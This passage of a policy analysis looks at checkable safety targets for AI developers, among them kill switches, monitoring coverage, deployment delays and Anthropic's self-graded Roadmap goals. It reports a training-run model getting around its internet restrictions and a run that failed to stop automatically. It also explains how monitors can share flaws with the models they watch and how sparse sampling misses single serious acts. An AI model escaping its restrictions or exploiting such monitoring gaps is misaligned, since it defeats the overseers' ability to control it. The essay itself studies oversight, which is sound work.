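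Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the engineers account for failures with a common cause. If two systems on an aircraft each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one in every 100 failures has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

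Operating experience can also correct the estimates. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with five core meltdowns at large commercial plants: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American benchmark, although four of the five happened under other regulators and the three at Fukushima had the same cause.

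AI developers have much less to work with. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that nuclear risk assessment covers a limited set of accidents, all involving damage to the core, while the risks from AI are broader and vaguer. For the most serious ones, there are no past cases to study and no frequency statistics. Common causes of failure are also a serious problem. If a developer uses one model to monitor another and trained both in similar ways, the flaw that makes the monitored model misbehave might also stop the monitor from noticing.

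### Proposals for numerical limits on AI risk

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks each developer to state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, measured for example in deaths or economic damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to recent proposals that would keep capability thresholds but base them on quantitative levels of risk and models of specific scenarios. A developer could then explain why it set a threshold at a particular level.

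*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps for building a quantitative risk model and applies them to cyberattacks. In a much simpler example with invented numbers, 50 criminal groups each have a 10% chance of attempting a major attack in a given year, for an average of five attempts. An AI model raises each attempt's chance of success from 4% to 6%, which adds an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year. If each successful attack does $500 million of damage, the AI model adds $50 million a year in expected harm. The developer could compare this with a limit of, say, $100 million a year.

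The estimate has four uncertain inputs: the number of groups, how often they try, how much the model helps them and how much damage they do. If each could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the result could be about nine times too high or too low (3^√4). The expected harm is then between about $6 million and $450 million. To be confident of staying under $100 million, the developer would need an estimate below about $11 million.

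### Rough estimates now, or false precision?

Supporters of numerical targets argue that developers already judge the risk when they release a model, and that writing "very unlikely" only hides that judgement. A published estimate lets a reviewer see which input matters most and collect better evidence on it. It also exposes disagreements that words can hide, such as when two auditors both accept Anthropic's wording but one thinks the risk is six times as high as the other does.

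Karnofsky, who later worked on Anthropic's 2026 policy, said that waiting for better science could take decades. He recommended that companies develop risk management as they develop software, by releasing early versions and improving them. On this view, critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. He was defending preliminary safety commitments, but the argument works at least as well for estimates, since they are supposed to change with new evidence, whereas a commitment does not serve its purpose if a company changes it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

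The case against numbers is that they look more reliable than they are. A reader who sees "$50 million" may forget the range, and a company under pressure to release a model can adjust four uncertain inputs until the estimate is low enough. Capability thresholds already create a similar temptation. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A limit on estimated risk could make the pressure worse, because an outsider can repeat a capability test but can't easily refute a guess about the number of criminal groups.

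These objections are much stronger against using an estimate as a pass mark than against publishing it. When an estimate's range runs from far below the limit to far above it, an auditor can't honestly certify that the company has met the limit, but can still publish a separate estimate from the same evidence and explain where it differs from the company's.

Developers could also build a track record by forecasting events common enough to check, such as how many ways around their filters outsiders will find in the next six months. A good record would not prove that a developer's estimates of catastrophic risk are right, since catastrophes may have quite different causes. But if its forecasts of ordinary failures were regularly wrong by a factor of ten, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its estimates of rare ones.

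## Which target-setting rules work without a measurable outcome?

Most of the rules that make an emissions target checkable concern its wording and timing, so AI developers can use them even though nobody can measure AI risk in a unit comparable to tonnes of emissions. The table lists eight rules for emissions targets and shows whether each needs a measured outcome.

| Rule | Works without a measured outcome? | Reason |
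|---|---|---|
| Outside validation | In part | A validator can check that a target is clear, but not that it is ambitious enough |
| Fixed scope | Yes | A company can list the models, sites and activities that a promise covers |
| Base year | For inputs and delays only | Companies have records of past spending and response times, but old test scores may not be comparable with new ones |
| Interim dates | Yes | They need only stages that an outsider can recognise as finished |
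| Recalculation triggers | Yes, with changes | A named event, such as a more capable model, can reopen the target, though there may be no base figure to recalculate |
| Minimum yearly improvement | No | Nobody knows what rate would be enough, and coverage of a practice can't rise above 100% |
| Share of a global total | No | There is no agreed total of acceptable risk to divide |
| Compulsory report when a target ends or the company drops it | Yes | A company can report any target as met, missed or dropped |

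A validator of AI targets has no equivalent of SBTi's minimum rate of emissions cuts. It could reject "we will improve our monitoring" because that target has no pass condition. But it would have no firm basis for preferring a promise to stop a misbehaving model within 35 seconds over a promise to stop it within 35 minutes, unless experts agreed on how quickly such a model could do serious harm.

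Targets set against a base year don't work for model behaviour because the tests become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If a model misbehaves in 4% of tests and its successor in 2%, the successor may be better behaved or just better at spotting tests. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so a fixed test can still help to rank models, but a ranking is not enough to verify a promise to halve misbehaviour every year.

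OpenAI has used something like a recalculation trigger. On 7 August 2026 it determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity abilities, then extended a monitoring rule to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The trigger's weakness is that OpenAI decides whether it has occurred, whereas SBTi's 5% rule leaves a company less discretion.

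### Practices and inputs

An absolute target for a practice sets a level that the company must meet no matter how much it grows. OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, is meant to halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds, regardless of how many jobs are running. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. When a monitoring system sends a stop instruction, Control Room refuses the job's later requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses permission to continue.

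An auditor could test OpenAI's 35-second kill switch by starting trial jobs at random times, ordering them to stop and timing how long each takes. If none of 300 trials took longer than 35 seconds, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% (3 ÷ 300) of stops would take longer. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed any independent results or how often it has used the system.

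Timing starts only when Control Room receives the instruction, but the delay before that can matter more. In September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, which seems to describe the same incident, reports that the run failed to stop automatically and that this caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

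OpenAI already had a target for the time people take to decide. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the company's August procedures, under which the monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff should pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together with the 35 seconds, that allows about an hour from detection to halt. If the August rule covered the September run, that run seems to have gone well past the limit. An auditor who timed only Control Room would pass OpenAI, so the target should cover the whole interval from the first sign of trouble to the halt.

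OpenAI's promise to monitor all its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) is absolute too. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company monitors every such run, every evaluation and every environment with tool access for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most of the work on somewhat weaker models. An auditor could match Control Room's job IDs against the monitoring records and count any covered job without a record as a breach.

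A company can monitor everything and still examine little of it closely. OpenAI first runs lightweight classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A stronger AI reviewer then checks everything they flag and a random 5% of the rest. If a model misbehaves in a way the classifiers don't recognise, the reviewer has a 5% chance of receiving any one instance and a 64% chance of receiving at least one of 20 (1 − 0.95^20). The random sample therefore helps with repeated faults but is nearly useless against a single serious act.

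A developer can also set targets for the resources it commits. GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. A promise to keep that figure at 20% or more would be an intensity target, while a promise to employ at least 200 security engineers would be an absolute one.

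Payroll and computing records make the headcount target and the spending rule easy to check, but both are a poor guide to safety. The company could reach 200 staff by changing job titles. A monitor that worked better at half the cost would make the company safer but put it in breach of the spending rule.

### Delays

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, which Amodei compared to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exemption for safety work.

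The developer can go on using its older models in the meantime, so a 90-day wait sets research back by less than 90 days. If the new model would make research s times as fast, the loss from a wait of W days is

days lost = W × (1 − 1/s)

If a model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set the developer's research back 45 days, and Anthropic's 14-day rule would set it back 7. The 90-day wait would set research back about 8 days if the model made it only 10% faster, and 81 days if the model made it ten times as fast. The delay therefore grows with the speedup the model would provide, without anyone having to measure the risk.

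To check that a developer waited before using a new model to work on its successors, an auditor needs the date training ended and the date that work began. Both should be in the company's job records. Most disputes would be about which models and which work the rule covers. Suppose "much stronger" means a gain of 20% on some index of abilities. A developer could build two models in a row that each gain 15%, for a total gain of 32% (1.15 × 1.15), without ever having to wait. The rule could prevent this by measuring each gain from the last model that was subject to a wait.

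The exemption for safety work is harder to tighten. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and work that makes models more capable. Much research is both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. An outside evaluator could examine a random sample of the exempt jobs, though two evaluators would sometimes disagree about how to classify them.

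Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start, so no outsider can audit the delay. The blog concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change. Still, an outsider can check a delay much more easily if it is measured from a recorded event than from an unpublished plan.

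### Anthropic's graded goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the fullest public list of dated safety goals from a developer whose record outsiders can follow over time. Anthropic says in its policy that it will "openly grade" its progress on them and requires its risk reports to discuss any goals it missed. The table combines the current list with the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). Claude's constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

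| Goal | First target date | Pass condition | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | One to three projects under way | Declared met on 2 April |
| Review data retention | 1 April 2026 | An internal report, then a new goal or a statement that there would be none | Report finished on 29 March; no new goal |
| Plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | A list of components, with costs and timelines | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
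| Trace outputs to a particular set of model weights | 30 September 2026 | A prototype | Declared met |
| Propose AI policies | 1 July 2026 | Publication | Declared met on 8 July |
| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Several checks on training data and models | Retired, partly done |
| Find ways around safety filters automatically | 1 January 2027 | Findings more substantial than the bug bounty's | Declared met early |
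| Propose policies on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Publication | Open |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Effective investigations with little or no human involvement | Open |
| Monitor AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical activities, analysed by AI | Open |
| Propose policies on the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | A proposal, or an explanation for not making one | Open |
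| Improve security generally | 1 July 2027 | "A strong majority" of a list of improvements | Open |

All twelve goals have dates, but their pass conditions vary widely. The goal on safety filters has the best evidence. Anthropic's automated system won 23 of its 24 contests with the bounty hunters (eight questions on each of three generations of filters) and drew the other. At the other extreme, Anthropic could pass the data retention goal by announcing that it would set no further goal, and it passed that way.

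Anthropic grades itself, and some of the grades look generous. It says it "broadly achieved" the plan for a secure environment four and a half months after the first deadline, but admits it did not focus on physical security. It retired the constitution goal 18 days after the deadline. By its own account, it had not tested its arguments about alignment as much as it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. An outside grader would probably have marked the constitution goal "partly missed".

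Anthropic also changed when the 90-day period starts. It first promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version, and described the change as a clarification. Deployment can come months after the internal update.

Even so, the record is much better than the one companies left when they silently dropped emissions targets. Anthropic preserves the original wording of each goal, logs each change and gives a reason, so readers have the information they need to dispute its grades. The obvious improvement is an outside grader. Amodei has said that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). METR's team at Anthropic could grade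 the goals from the same records the company uses.

### Rewriting a vague clause

The "eyes on everything" goal calls for "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities". Two auditors could easily disagree about which activities are critical and when records become comprehensive. Here is one way to rewrite the goal, with invented figures:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
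| Scope | Every job that trains, tests or uses a model at least as capable as the best one on sale on 1 January 2027, on any computer that Anthropic owns or rents, including contractors' jobs |
| Target | A central log records each job, and an AI reviewer examines the record within 24 hours |
| Dates | Training jobs by 1 January 2027; all other jobs by 1 April |
| Evidence | The log and the reviewer's results, compared with the data centres' own usage records |
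| Checker | An outside evaluator with a fixed term, who draws 300 jobs at random each quarter; Anthropic passes if none lacks a record or a review |
| Changes | Anthropic publishes any change and its reasons 60 days ahead, and can't change a target it has already missed; the next result appears under both the old and the new wording |
| Final report | Within 30 days of each date, the checker publishes how many jobs passed, failed or were impossible to judge |

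The evaluator draws the sample from the data centres' usage records because a sample drawn from the log could not include jobs missing from it. As with the stop trials, 300 clean results would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of jobs were missing from the log. The scope includes contractors because Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed to cover contractors' chats for eleven months.

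Anthropic could meet this target without becoming any safer. Suppose the AI reviewer raises 100 alerts a day and staff can investigate only 20. The company could hire more investigators, or it could make the reviewer less sensitive so that it raises only 20 alerts a day. The second option is cheaper, and every job would still have a record and a review. Staff could also give risky work to several models just below the capability line, or to a partner whose computers are outside the scope, much as the cement maker could hand a kiln's work to a contractor.

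The checker could make this harder by planting misbehaviour in some trial jobs and counting how often a person steps in within an hour. Anthropic would then have a reason to keep the reviewer sensitive and employ enough investigators. But as in tests of evaluators, the planted misbehaviour would cover only what the checker has thought of.

### Do measurable targets crowd out other risks?

Staff who work on a public goal with a deadline have less time for everything else. Anthropic wants its Roadmap to shift some effort this way, since it calls the goals a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments. In May 2026, it postponed its plan for a secure research environment to put more people on general security improvements. Both goals were on the public list, so outsiders could see that one was delayed for the other. If the people had come from work on a risk that wasn't on the list,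 the Roadmap probably wouldn't have shown the move.

The risks that are hardest to measure are the most likely to be left out of a developer's goals. Since Anthropic retired the constitution goal, the Roadmap has had five open goals, none listed under alignment. Two call for policy papers. Some of the monitoring work bears on alignment, and Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. Waiting may be wiser than rushing to adopt a poor measure. But anyone who judged the company's priorities by its dated goals would now conclude that alignment matters less to it than publishing policy proposals.

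Removing the targets would not solve this, because safety work also competes with product releases and revenue, which have their own dates and figures. A safety team without a public deadline may find it harder to keep its staff when a release is late. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge a developer's decisions. For example, Anthropic will extend its current training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it has published no standard for "satisfied", so outsiders can't tell whether it ended the delay too soon.

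Having no checkable targets therefore seems to do more harm than crowding out, although no study of AI developers has measured either harm. That could change if a company had dozens of targets, or if governments and customers treated a full score as proof of safety. A developer could guard against that by keeping the list short and giving its outside reviewers time, perhaps a quarter of each review, to investigate risks that no target covers.
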